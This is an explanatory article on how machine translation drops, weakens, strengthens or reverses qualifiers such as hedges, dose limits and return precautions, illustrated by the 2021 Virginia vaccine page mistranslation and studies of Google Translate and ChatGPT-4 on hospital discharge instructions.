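# How machine translation changes hedges, warnings and dosage caveats in AI-generated advice

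## What qualifiers do and where translation can change them

AI-generated advice often passes through machine translation, the automatic conversion of text from one language into another, because the person asking, the source documents and the model do not always use the same language. Careful advice contains qualifiers, which are words or phrases that limit a statement by lowering its certainty or restricting when and how far it holds. A translation can change these qualifiers even when it gets the subject of the advice right.

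Take an invented reply from a health chatbot to someone with a fever:

> This is probably viral; take up to four tablets a day, and come back if the fever lasts three days.

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "probably", that lowers the certainty of a claim, while a booster, such as "definitely", raises it. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), citing the linguist Ken Hyland, gives "might" as an example of a hedge and "proven" as an example of a booster. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how language models put risk into words, also counts softeners like "somewhat" as hedges.

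"Up to four tablets a day" is a dose limit, and the patient needs the number, the ceiling ("up to") and the period ("a day"). "Come back if the fever lasts three days" is a warning that a long fever needs a doctor. It contains a condition, "if the fever lasts three days", which sets when the instruction applies. Hospitals call such warnings return precautions, the part of discharge instructions that lists the symptoms for which a patient should return. A translation can keep "come back" but garble the condition.

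Studies of medical translation count errors that could harm a patient, but they rarely record what happened to the hedges. The main study of certainty changes, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), does track hedges, but it covers language models rewriting English text in English, not translating it.

### Certainty and permission in one word

In "this may be viral", "may" expresses uncertainty about a fact, but in "you may take four tablets" it gives permission. "Must" can likewise express a conclusion ("you must be dehydrated"), an order ("you must drink more") or, with "not", a prohibition ("you must not drive").

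Linguists call the certainty sense epistemic modality. Van der Auwera and Ammann, in *Epistemic Possibility*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, use the term situational modality for permission and obligation. They read one of their examples, "You may leave the hospital after a week," as a permission. It could equally be a forecast, and an English reader can tell which only from the context.

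A translator often cannot leave that question open. In a companion chapter on 207 languages, van der Auwera and Ammann found 36 that, like English, have both possibility markers and necessity markers that can express either sense. Another 66 have such markers for only possibility or only necessity, and the remaining 105 have none. The English pattern is typical of Europe and sporadic or absent nearly everywhere else.

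Hungarian falls in the middle group. The verb *lehet* covers both permission and uncertainty, but it takes an infinitive in "am I allowed to go home?" and a "that" clause in "I may be coming", so the grammar shows which sense the speaker means. Evenki, a Siberian language, separates the senses fully, with one set of verb forms for what circumstances allow or require and another for how sure the speaker is. But the certainty suffixes cover a range that English divides. The chapter translates the same suffix as "maybe" in one sentence and "probably" in another. A translator has to decide whether "may" means permission or a guess when translating into Evenki, and how strong the guess is when translating out of it.

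Languages also mark certainty in different parts of the sentence. Of the 240 languages in *Epistemic Possibility*, 65 can express "may be" with a verb construction, 84 use affixes on the verb instead, and 91 rely on other markers, such as particles or adverbs like "maybe". Spoken Tibetan has no modal verbs for this purpose. Vokurková's *Epistemic modalities in spoken Tibetan* describes a system of verb endings, along with adverbs. According to the literature reviewed in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), Japanese speakers often soften a claim with a particle at the end of the sentence, while English and French speakers rely on modal verbs and adverbs. A hedge that is a separate word near the start of an English sentence may therefore have to become a syllable near the end of its translation.

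Neighbouring languages cause fewer problems, but they still cause some. French *pouvoir* covers both senses much as "may" does, as WALS's *Situational Possibility* notes, so a French translation can often keep the ambiguity. In German, *müssen* matches "must" in positive instructions, but *müssen nicht* usually means "do not have to", and a prohibition needs *dürfen nicht*. Translating "you must not" word for word therefore turns a prohibition into an option. The Virginia vaccine page on which "not required" became "not necessary" shows a related error, confusing what a rule requires with what a person needs.

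### Five kinds of change

The table uses invented examples. Its last column gives the meaning that a reader would take from the translation, put back into English.

| Change | Original advice | Meaning after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Take up to four tablets a day. | Take four tablets a day. |
| Weakened | Come back if the fever lasts three days. | You could come back if the fever lasts three days. |
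| Strengthened | This is probably viral. | This is almost certainly viral. |
| Reversed | You must not take a fifth tablet. | You do not have to take a fifth tablet. |
| Attached to the wrong part | Take up to four tablets a day, and come back if the fever lasts three days. | If the fever lasts three days, take up to four tablets a day and come back. |

"Weakened" and "strengthened" describe the claim or instruction here, not the qualifier, because a weaker hedge makes a stronger claim. The categories also overlap. If a translation omits "probably", it both drops a hedge and strengthens a claim. Anyone coding such changes has to record both whether the translation kept the wording and whether it made the text more or less certain. The certainty shift is the difference in expressed certainty between a text and its translated or rewritten version.

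*ACES* (2022) includes examples of dropped and strengthened qualifiers. It is a test set for metrics, the programs that grade translations automatically. One item gives a German sentence about a freedom that could end under a new regulation, with an acceptable English translation that uses "could end" and a faulty one that uses "will end". In other items, the faulty translation has no modal verb. The researchers wrote these errors by hand to test whether metrics detect them, so the set doesn't show how often any translation system makes them. They also left out "may" in the sense of permission, which is the sense used in dosage advice such as "you may take four tablets".

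Reversals of meaning do occur in real output. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages* (2026) reports a sentence whose correct translation is "Cowardice is contagious". A language model using rule-based tools wrote instead that one person's fear does not affect others. Another translation left out that a woman's voice was angry. Neither sentence is advice, and endangered languages are among the hardest tests of translation. But both results read as ordinary English, so nothing in the wording would alert a reader to the error.

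Researchers differ on how large a change in meaning must be to count. *ACES* treats "might", "may" and "could" as equivalent, while Cohn-Gordon and Goodman (2019), in *Lost in Machine Translation*, count a merger of "could" and "might" as a loss of meaning. They collected 500 pairs of different English sentences that Fairseq, a neural translation toolkit, had translated into the same German sentence. In 16 pairs the lost distinction was one of modality, typically between "could" and "might", which both became *können*; in 54 it was tense. They selected only pairs that had merged, so 16 in 500 is the share of mergers that involved modality, not an error rate. A patient would probably not act differently on "could" and "might". The loss would matter more in another of their examples, where Fairseq and Google Translate both translated "I cut my finger" and "I cut my finger off" into the same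 French sentence.

### How the two kinds of system produce a translation

A neural machine translation system is a model trained specifically to translate, from large collections of sentences paired with their translations. It writes the translation one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word, given the source sentence and the words already written. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the steps:

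P(translation | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | source, word 1) × P(word 3 | source, words 1 and 2) × …

The system then picks the most likely word at each step, or extends several promising partial sentences and chooses the best at the end. This procedure gives "probably" no more weight than "tablets", although a doctor might consider it more important. It can also translate two different English sentences identically, for example when *können* is the most likely German verb in both cases.

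Cohn-Gordon and Goodman argue that such losses are avoidable in principle. Languages differ in what their speakers must express, but speakers of nearly any language can express a given distinction if they want to. Their method scored each candidate on how likely it was as a translation and on how likely a second model was to recover the original sentence from it. They tested it on 750 news sentences translated from English into German, then translated the German back into English (back-translation) and compared the result with the original. They measured overlap in wording with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. The method raised the score for the back-translated English from 43.35 to 47.34 and the score for the German itself from 37.42 to 38.29. They did not score hedges separately.

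A general language model also writes word by word, but it learned from all kinds of text and can do tasks other than translation. This gives users some control through the prompt. They can tell the model to keep every condition and limit, or they can ask for a shorter or simpler translation, which makes the model rewrite as well as translate. *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that rewriting an English text can shift its certainty even when the meaning stays close to the source. Models may also have a weak grasp of the vocabulary of certainty. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, used controlled stories to test whether models choose the certainty expression that fits the evidence, and found their performance limited and not robust.

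The two kinds of system are becoming harder to tell apart in the products people use. Google Translate used statistical methods in 2006 and moved to neural networks in 2016, according to Google's history of the service. Google has since begun to add its general model Gemini, starting in the United States and India with English and nearly 20 other languages, according to The Decoder's *Google's new live translation beta uses Gemini to preserve tone and rhythm*. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 36 entries to the field's annual comparison in 2025 also used language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, and human translations made the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. The programme for the 2026 conference, on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, lists several entries in which teams of language-model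 agents divide the task.

Those rankings measure general quality on texts such as news, speech and fiction. They are a good reason not to assume that an error from 2019 persists in 2026, but they don't count lost hedges. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), which covers 54 languages, offers more relevant evidence. Both kinds of system translated more literally than humans did, though recent language models had narrowed the gap considerably. Literal translation probably both helps and harms qualifiers. It should help an explicit "probably" survive, but it is also how "must not" becomes *müssen nicht* ("need not").

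### Why a fluent translation can hide the loss

Translation researchers distinguish fluency, how well formed the output is, from adequacy, how much of the source's meaning it keeps. "This is viral" is fluent English, but it is an inadequate translation of a sentence that meant "This is probably viral". A reader who sees only the English can't tell that "probably" was dropped.

People seem to judge translations by what they can see. In a small pilot, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), users reacted more strongly to clumsy wording than to wrong meaning. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor used four short Spanish messages, shown beside their English translations, to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps and find a lost item. For each message, the visitor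 rated the translation and then picked which of two pictures showed the right place. Two translations contained planted errors. In one, a message about stepping on letters and signs in many languages became an instruction to write them, which pointed to the wrong exhibit.

Visitors highly proficient in Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed errors of meaning. Those with no Spanish noticed no errors, not even the clumsy sentences that English speakers had flagged when the researchers checked the materials beforehand. When an error of meaning pointed to the wrong picture, visitors with little or no Spanish chose that picture more often.

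The task was deliberately trivial and none of the planted errors was a missing hedge, so applying the result to medical advice is an inference, though it seems a safe one. A lost qualifier changes the meaning but usually leaves the grammar intact, and even people with some Spanish missed errors of that type. The museum visitors also had the Spanish in front of them, while a patient using a chatbot with built-in translation may never see the original.

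### Three positions for a translation layer

A translation layer is any step in a system that translates a question, a source document or an answer. If that step drops a qualifier, its position in the system determines who doesn't receive the qualifier and whether anyone could notice.

Machine translation of a user's question can change the question the model answers. Suppose a patient writes in Spanish that she has possibly taken six tablets, and the model receives "I took six tablets". Its reply can be accurate, well hedged and faithfully translated, and still answer a question she did not ask. A reviewer who compared only the reply with its translation would miss the error.

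Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, and those documents may also have been translated. If the translation of a medicine leaflet dropped the words "up to", the model receives the leaflet without them. The error then recurs in every answer that draws on that leaflet, whatever language the patient writes in.

When a translation layer handles the answer, it is the last step before the patient reads it. The model may have written "probably" and the patient may read a flat statement. This position is the easiest to audit because the system can store both versions, but no later step could catch the mistake. A system built around English may well translate both the question and the answer. A multilingual model that replies directly in the patient's language has no separate translation layer, although readers of different languages may still interpret its hedges differently.

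Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, also locates risk between the stages of a system. For spoken health assistants, these are what patients say, what the system interprets, and what patients then understand and do. Hussein proposes that clinicians name the critical failures in advance and that any one of them block deployment, however good the average score. The paper's example is a hypothetical Somali-language check-up after surgery in which the assistant misses a red flag. Nobody has tested the framework yet, but its objection to averages also applies to qualifiers, because a translation with nineteen sound sentences and one reversed warning would score well on most scales.

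### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. When calibration is perfect, claims made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

Suppose a chatbot tells 100 patients with fevers "this is probably viral", and readers take "probably" to mean about 70%. (Terranova and colleagues stress that real readers understand a hedge as a range, but a single number keeps the arithmetic simple.) If tests later show that 70 of the patients had a virus, the chatbot is well calibrated on this claim, because its stated confidence matches the results.

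If translation then drops the hedge, all 100 patients read "this is viral" and take it as close to 100% certain. The diagnosis is still right for only 70 of them, so the stated confidence now exceeds accuracy by about 30 percentage points. The other 30 patients have lost the word that might have made them watch for other symptoms.

A reviewer who checks the translations one at a time for factual errors could easily miss this loss of calibration, because "this is viral" is true for each of the 70 patients with a virus. Calibration is a property of a whole set of statements, so it can't be judged from a single translation. Translation can also make advice underconfident. If the translation layer turns "probably" into "possibly" and readers take that as 40%, the advice is underconfident by 30 points, and some patients may ignore sound guidance.

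A reviewer can measure a certainty shift by comparing the original with the translation, but measuring calibration also requires knowing who turned out to have a virus. A translation can misstate the original's certainty and still improve calibration, because models are often overconfident before translation. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2023 experiment in which language models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. If a model like that is right 70% of the time, a translation that softens its claims to "probably" makes what the patient reads better calibrated, even though it is unfaithful to the original.

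## The Virginia vaccine page: "not required" translated as "not necessary"

In January 2021, the COVID-19 vaccine FAQ on the Virginia Department of Health's website told English readers that the state would not make the vaccine mandatory. Readers who switched the page to Spanish were told that the vaccine was "not necessary". People, not a chatbot, had written the advice, and Google Translate had translated it. This was a single error that readers happened to notice, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate, and nobody scored the page for harm or certainty. But journalists recorded the wording before and after the correction, along with the department's argument that the Spanish was sound.

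### How the error came to light

The page used a Google Translate widget, a menu that translates the page when the reader picks a language. Medscape's *Lost in Translation* (2021) places it at the top of the page. According to WRIC, a Richmond television station, the department relied on Google Translate for more than 90 languages. With a widget like this, the public can see a Spanish translation that nobody at the department has read.

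Students at George Mason University spotted the sentence and told their professor, Rebecca Vargas-Jackson. She sat on the state's vaccination advisory workgroup, which raised the problem at a meeting in early January (Manzanares, 2021). The Virginian-Pilot first reported the story on 11 January. Two days later the department's director of communications, Maria Reppas, defended the translation in an email to WRIC. She did not answer when asked whether the department had updated the page, but the Spanish had changed by the time the station's report appeared. The new sentence began "La vacuna no será obligatoria para los virginianos" ("The vaccine will not be mandatory for Virginians"). In the rest of it, the department explained that nobody would face a legal penalty for refusing the vaccine and recommended getting it once it was available.

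Medscape describes the correction as quick, but Type Investigations (2021) and Graham, in *Carroll Foy announces proposals for stronger communication with Latinx community*, report that the faulty wording stayed up for nearly a month. Both accounts can be right if nobody complained for weeks and the department acted soon after someone did. The wording would then have first appeared in mid-December 2020.

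The reports also quote the sentence differently. WRIC gives the English as "the vaccine is not required" and the Spanish as "la vacuna no es necesaria". Medscape has "will not be required for Virginians" and "no sera necesario". Medscape's English is probably closer to the original, because the corrected Spanish keeps the future tense and the phrase "for Virginians". Its Spanish looks less reliable, because the accent on *será* is missing and *necesario* is masculine although *vacuna* is feminine. All the accounts include a form of *necesario* ("necessary"), the word that changed the meaning.

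### What "necesaria" allows

The Spanish word *necesario* can refer to an obligation or a need. *No es necesario que venga* is a polite way to tell someone they don't have to come, while *el agua es necesaria para la vida* ("water is necessary for life") states a need. On a health department's page, *la vacuna no es necesaria* can therefore mean "nobody will make you have the vaccine" or "you don't need the vaccine". The English "have to" has a similar overlap. *Use of Modality and Negation in Semantically-Informed Syntactic MT*, a 2015 paper on machine translation, contrasts "He had to stop. The road was blocked", which describes a circumstance, with "You have to stop", which describes an obligation.

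Logicians separate the force of such words from their flavor, as *A logical theory for conditional weak ontic necessity based on context update* (2022) explains. Force is how many of the relevant possibilities a claim covers: "must" covers all of them and "might" only some. Flavor is which possibilities are relevant, for instance those that the rules allow or those that fit what the speaker knows. One of the paper's examples, "Bob must go to school", is true if Bob goes to school in every possibility that the rules allow. The Virginia sentences come out like this:

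- "The vaccine is not required": in some of the possibilities where the reader obeys the rules, the reader goes unvaccinated.
- "The vaccine is not necessary", read as a statement about health: in some of the possibilities where the reader is properly protected, the reader goes unvaccinated.

It was true that the vaccine was "not required". Saying it was "not necessary" contradicted medical advice, because health experts were strongly recommending it. Neither claim implies the other. For example, no law requires people in Virginia to wear a coat in January, but most of them need one.

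This differs from the German mistake of translating "must not" as *müssen nicht*, where the "not" cancels the obligation. The Spanish sentence kept the meaning of the "not" and the modal force. Only the flavor changed, so a checker looking for a missing "not" or modal verb would have passed the sentence. Even back-translation might have missed the change, because *no es necesaria* can be translated back into English as "is not required".

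*Obligatoria* would have removed the ambiguity, because it refers only to obligation. With that change alone, Spanish readers, like readers of the English sentence, would have known that the vaccine was optional but not whether to get it. The department's revision also added the recommendation, so readers could hardly take "not mandatory" to mean "not worth having".

### The department's defence

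Reppas told WRIC that "Many Spanish speakers do read this form as it was intended", by which she meant that the vaccine was not mandatory. This is a reasonable claim about Spanish, though it depends partly on the grammar. An impersonal sentence such as *no será necesario vacunarse* ("it will not be necessary to get vaccinated") leans towards her reading. The wording that WRIC quoted, *la vacuna no es necesaria*, describes the vaccine itself as unnecessary and is harder to defend.

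In December 2020 Shanteny Jackson, a community health worker in Richmond, told WHRO, a Virginia public broadcaster, that many people in Latino and other non-white communities were wary of a government-sponsored vaccine. Undocumented families also feared that seeking medical help would expose them to the immigration authorities. A clear statement that the state would not force the vaccine on them could have been useful to these readers, and those who understood *necesaria* as Reppas intended did get that message.

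But Reppas gave no figures for the "many" or for those who read the sentence the other way. Elizabeth Torres, who directed the Hispanic Resource Center of Coastal Virginia, answered the point about intention in 13News Now's *Advocates applaud VDH vaccination call center for focus on Spanish-speaking communities*. "We cannot read intentions," she said. "We can only read the black and white."

The mistranslation could have done serious harm to this audience. Latinos were about 9% of Virginia's population but had at one point made up over 40% of its COVID-19 cases, WHRO reported, partly because of outbreaks at chicken processing plants. In a national survey from November 2020, 71% of Latinos said they would take a vaccine if it were free and health professionals had judged it safe. The other 29% did not say they would, and an official page telling them they didn't need the vaccine could have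 decided them against it. According to *Perceptions of Spanish-language COVID-19 video messaging among the Hispanic community*, reluctant people most often cite uncertainty and a perceived lack of good information.

Even if only one Spanish reader in ten took the sentence to be about need, the department would have gained nothing by keeping *necesaria*, because *obligatoria* gives the other nine the same message and gives the tenth the right one. The defence shows that *necesaria* was a possible translation, but not that it was a good choice for a public health page.

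Nobody appears to have measured whether the sentence kept anyone from getting vaccinated. By 13 January, Latinos accounted for 9% of the Virginians who had received a dose and 21% of the state's COVID-19 hospitalisations, according to Bell, in *Google Translate Causes Vaccine Mishap*. That gap can't simply be attributed to the website, because the early figures depended heavily on who was eligible, and in mid-December only health workers and residents of long-term care homes were. Later obstacles included a fear among immigrants, described in Medscape's report, that accepting a federal benefit would damage a citizenship application. In South Carolina, a journalist who helped Spanish speakers book appointments told Medscape that some sites asked for a Social Security number, although vaccination did not require one. In *Analysis of Language Translations of State Governments' Coronavirus Disease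 2019 Vaccine Websites*, Tensmeyer, Dinh and colleagues (2022) noted a lack of research on how the translation of government websites affects health disparities.

### After the correction

The department fixed the one sentence but kept using Google Translate. Bell summarises reporting by Sabrina Moreno, who found that the department relied mainly on Google Translate and three marketing agencies to translate critical vaccine information. None of the agencies listed translation among its services. According to Graham's *VDH caught using Google Translate for Spanish version of COVID-19 page again*, a journalist discovered in February that the Spanish version of the new vaccine registration site also came from Google Translate, and called it "workable but not adequate". A department representative told 13News Now that the site had used the machine version for two days because of a delay in loading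 the professional translation, and that the department's equity team would also check future professional translations.

Late in 2021 a state-ordered audit criticised the department for repeatedly using Google Translate for critical vaccine information. Leonor and Moreno reported in *Audit finds Virginia agencies have failed to provide proper language access* that about three in four of the agencies surveyed said they could not meet the needs of people with limited English most of the time. The auditors interviewed nobody with limited English, which is a serious gap in a study of whether such people can understand what the state tells them.

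By March 2025 the department had a translation manager, a library of translated documents and a list of vendors, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Language Access Resource Guide* (2025). The department's Spanish-language plan for 2025–2027, the *Plan de Acceso Lingüístico y para Personas con Discapacidades*, promises a concerted effort to use qualified translators. But the published plan contains an error, which either a person or a program could have made. Its definition of adequate access refers to people with limited *Spanish* ("dominio limitado del español") instead of limited English.

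Many public health websites besides Virginia's used machine translation in 2021. Type Investigations reviewed 113 public health websites and found machine translation on 68 of them, with Google as the provider in every case where it could identify one. A Google representative told the outlet that public health translations "should have translations verified". In October 2021, before the US rule on human review of machine-translated text, Tensmeyer and colleagues examined vaccine websites for the 50 states, Washington, D.C. and the federal government. In 19 of these 52 jurisdictions, information about the vaccine's safety and efficacy was available in other languages only through machine translation. The researchers recorded whether translations existed and who or what had produced them, but not whether they were accurate.

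The Virginia translation is now nearly six years old, and a current system might well choose *obligatoria*. Serious errors persist for languages with less training data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, a January 2026 study, gives examples from Google's Gemini translating Nigerian Fulfulde into English. A sentence about the measures commonly used to quantify mortality became "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll." A question about shortness of breath became "Is it okay if your breath runs out?" An English speaker would probably question the second translation but could easily accept the first, because it is fluent and sounds like something a person might say.

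### What a disclaimer can do

Virginia attaches a general notice to machine-translated state websites. The English version, *Translation Disclaimer*, appears on the state's workers' compensation site. A Spanish version, *Renuncia*, appears on the site of the state health secretariat, which oversees the health department. The department's own site may not show this notice. The notice also names Smartling as the translation program, so it can't be the one that accompanied the Google translation in 2021.

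In it the state explains that automated software produced the translation and that some pages "may not be accurately translated". It does not guarantee accuracy, says the translations are not legally binding on it, and disclaims liability for losses, including those caused by relying on the text. The Spanish keeps the hedge as *es posible que* ("it is possible that"), but the heading, *Renuncia*, is less clear. On its own, the word usually means a resignation or the giving up of a right, and a Spanish reader would more readily recognise *descargo de responsabilidad* as a disclaimer. The word "assurances" has become *seguridad*, which normally means safety or security. A reader looking for a warning about the translation might not recognise this as one.

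Such a notice has some value. A person reading fluent Spanish on a government website may assume a Spanish speaker wrote or approved it, and the notice corrects that assumption. It may also prompt a cautious reader to ask someone else, and it may help the state in a legal dispute.

The notice can't show which sentence is wrong, because it applies equally to the mistaken answer about necessity and to a correct statement that the vaccine is free. A reader who takes it seriously has reason to trust both a little less, and one who ignores it will believe both, but neither learns that *necesaria* should have been *obligatoria*. Checking would mean comparing the Spanish with the English, which the people who most need the translation can't do.

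The museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues did not test disclaimers, but it suggests why a warning may change little. Visitors who didn't know Spanish relied on bad translations because they couldn't judge the text and didn't know what else to do, not because they were confident in it. After each choice, the researchers told visitors whether they had picked the right picture. Visitors whose translations contained a misleading error tried harder to compare the two languages, but those not proficient in Spanish failed. They at least learned from the feedback that something was wrong, whereas a reader in Virginia who decided against the vaccine would have received no such signal.

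Under the Affordable Care Act, healthcare organisations that received federal funding once had to tell people, in the 15 most common languages of their state, that they had a right to an interpreter and free help. The Trump administration removed that requirement in August 2020, Medscape reported, four months before vaccinations began. Virginia's general notice offers no phone number, although the health department had a hotline. On 23 January 2021, the department announced a Spanish greeting for callers and access to interpreters for 200 languages in *VDH Enhances Spanish and Other Additional Language Services on the ASK-VDH-3 Hotline*. Printing that number beside the vaccine answer would have given doubtful readers someone to ask, but it would not have helped those who saw no reason to doubt a fluent Spanish sentence.

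## Hospital discharge instructions: doses, conditions and warnings after translation

The Virginia error was one sentence that readers happened to notice. In studies of hospital discharge instructions, researchers checked every sentence in a sample, so they can report error rates.

Patients leaving an American emergency department usually take home written instructions covering their diagnosis, medicines, follow-up appointments and return precautions. Hospitals often have translated leaflets for common diagnoses, but clinicians also type instructions with changed doses and conditions specific to the patient. A professional translation often takes several days, so many clinicians use Google Translate.

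People, not chatbots, wrote the advice in these studies. The researchers counted errors that could harm a patient, but none counted hedges or measured certainty. Discharge instructions do contain many other qualifiers, such as dose limits, conditions and warnings, and the published examples show how translation changed some of them.

### Google Translate in 2019

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) collected 100 sets of instructions that emergency clinicians had typed as free text, with extra weight on those that changed a patient's medication. Google Translate, which by then used neural networks, translated the 647 sentences into Spanish and Chinese, and bilingual translators translated them back into English. Two clinicians judged whether each sentence kept the right overall content, and a third settled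 disagreements. Clinicians also rated whether each inaccurate sentence could cause clinically significant or life-threatening harm.

The Spanish translations were accurate for 92% of sentences and the Chinese translations for 81%. Errors that could cause significant harm affected 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese. In the table, "harmful" covers both clinically significant and life-threatening potential harm.

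| Type of sentence | Number | Inaccurate, Spanish | Harmful, Spanish | Inaccurate, Chinese | Harmful, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and results | 307 | 7% | 2% | 18% | 5% |
| Follow-up | 160 | 9% | 5% | 22% | 12% |
| Medication | 82 | 9% | 6% | 26% | 16% |
| Return precautions | 107 | 13% | 2% | 23% | 9% |

Medication instructions and return precautions, which contain many of the doses and conditions, had higher error rates than explanations of the diagnosis. Errors in medication instructions were also more dangerous than errors in return precautions. In Spanish, five of the seven inaccurate medication sentences could have caused significant harm, compared with two of the 14 inaccurate return precautions. This is probably because a return precaution often lists several symptoms, so if one is mistranslated the patient can still read the others, whereas a medication sentence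 may contain only one instruction.

These counts are small, and the type of sentence did not predict inaccuracy once the researchers adjusted for other features. A spelling or grammar mistake in the English did, raising the odds of an inaccurate translation about 2.6 times in both languages. One clinician typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", a typo an English reader would have recognized, but "stain" was translated as "patch" in Spanish and "spot" in Chinese.

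The true error rate may be somewhat higher than reported. A second translator reviewed only the back-translations that looked wrong, to avoid counting a human mistake as Google's. If a back-translator unconsciously fixed a clumsy sentence, the review would have missed the original error.

### "Hold the kidney medicine"

Clinicians use "hold" to mean "stop taking for now". One of the instructions told the patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they spoke to their kidney doctor. The Chinese translation meant "Keep taking kidney medicine until you talk to your kidney doctor".

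The translation turned an instruction to stop into an instruction to continue. It still mentioned the medicine, the doctor and the condition ("until you talk"), so a reviewer checking that each element was present would have found nothing missing. Searching for a dropped "not" would also have missed the error, because the English sentence didn't contain one.

The Spanish translated back into English as "Keep the medication for the kidney", which is less clear because it could mean that the patient should go on taking the medicine or only that they should not throw it away. Neither translation gives the patient any reason to stop taking the medicine, and the clinicians rated both as life-threatening.

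"Hold" usually means "keep" or "grasp" in everyday English, so a system that outputs the most likely translation will tend to use one of those meanings. Khoong and colleagues classified the sentence as an atypical use of a normal word, and they advise clinicians to avoid jargon. "Stop taking the kidney medicine until you speak to your kidney doctor" would probably have survived translation, and is also clearer for English-speaking patients.

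### Conditions that moved or disappeared

Another sentence contained two instructions: to see the primary care doctor the next day for refills, and to seek immediate care if the patient developed confusion, severe abdominal pain or vomiting. The Spanish translation was accurate. The Chinese translation moved the symptoms to the start of the sentence, which made them a condition for both instructions. As translated, a patient with those symptoms should "go to your family doctor to get your medications refilled tomorrow" and also seek treatment immediately.

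Here the translation attached the condition to the wrong part of the advice. Patients who feel well are no longer told to get refills, and those who are confused and vomiting get two instructions with different deadlines. The clinicians rated the error clinically significant, although almost every phrase in the English has a counterpart in the Chinese.

The translation of a return precaution was worse. The English version listed worsening abdominal pain, inability to eat or drink because of vomiting, bloody diarrhoea, fainting ("if you pass out") and "any other concerning symptom". The Chinese translation omitted the abdominal pain and turned the fainting into "if you pass", which means nothing. It also dropped the word "concerning", so any other symptom became a reason to return. The warning became both too narrow and too broad, so a single label such as "weakened" would not describe the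 change. The clinicians rated this error clinically significant too.

In the Spanish version of that sentence, "if you pass out" became "if it happens outside". The clinicians rated this error clinically nonsignificant. That rating seems too lenient because the Spanish no longer lists fainting as a reason to come back.

Dose instructions could be wrong even when every number was right. One clinician typed instructions for three medicines with almost no punctuation between them: ibuprofen, 400 mg every six hours as needed; Valium, 5 mg every eight hours for muscle spasms; and lidocaine patches, on for 12 hours and off for 12. The Chinese translation kept all the numbers but dropped the name Valium, so the patient was to "take 5 mg muscle spasm" every eight hours. It also changed the condition for taking ibuprofen from inflammation to "infection". The Spanish translation kept the names and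 doses but had the patient plug in the lidocaine and turn it off. An automatic check that compared only the numbers would have passed both translations.

### Armenian, Farsi and five other languages

Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, tested Google Translate on 20 common phrases in seven languages spoken by patients in Los Angeles. Between March 2019 and February 2020, 20 bilingual volunteers who did not work in health care or as linguists each read the translations in their own language and explained them in English.

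The translation kept the overall meaning in 94% of ratings for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, 82.5% for Korean, 82% for Chinese, 77.5% for Vietnamese, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. The Spanish and Chinese figures are close to those of Khoong and colleagues, even though the raters here were laypeople. The Armenian figure is much less certain, with a confidence interval of 38% to 71%, because it comes from two people rating the same 20 phrases.

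One of the phrases, "You can take over the counter ibuprofen as needed for pain," became "You may take anti-tank missile as much as you need for pain" in Armenian. A patient would spot the missile immediately, but the error at the end of the sentence is more worrying. "As needed" refers to when the patient should take ibuprofen, while "as much as you need" removes any limit on the amount. If the volunteer's English was exact, a system that got "ibuprofen" right and made only this second mistake would have produced a fluent and dangerous sentence.

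In another example, a patient whose level of Coumadin, a blood thinner, was too high was supposed to stop taking it until a doctor had reviewed the results. The Chinese translation kept the prohibition and its condition but replaced Coumadin with soybeans, so a patient who followed it would have kept taking the drug.

The Farsi version of an instruction about a facial fracture lost a warning. The English prohibited both blowing the nose and putting pressure on the fracture. In the Farsi, pressure became the reason not to "explode" the nose, so a patient could conclude that pressing on the fracture in other ways was fine.

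### ChatGPT-4 against Google Translate

Two members of the 2019 team contributed to *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), which compared ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency instructions translated into Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Both systems translated about 90% or more of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, accuracy fell to about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, according to *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026). Up to 6% of instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors.

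An earlier conference summary, *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate for Translation* (Khoong, 2024), reports that ChatGPT accurately translated 94.6% of sentences in the 50 sets of instructions into Chinese, compared with 89.5% for Google Translate. Google's errors were significantly more common in return precautions and in sentences with faulty grammar.

*Harnessing Generative AI to Improve Patient Communication and Reduce Disparities* (Farrell, 2025) describes another case involving the instruction to hold the kidney medicine. ChatGPT-4 translated it correctly, while Google Translate rendered it in Russian as an instruction to continue the medicine. ChatGPT-4's success is only weak evidence that it handles reversals well in general, because the example had been in print since 2019. Google's failure is more informative because it shows the same misreading of "hold" in a third language, after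 Spanish and Chinese.

Kokorelias and colleagues attribute the poorer Russian results to complicated sentences and unusual word use in the English. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Spanish and Chinese translations came from the same instructions. Complicated English may be especially hard to translate into Russian, but then the results still depend partly on the target language.

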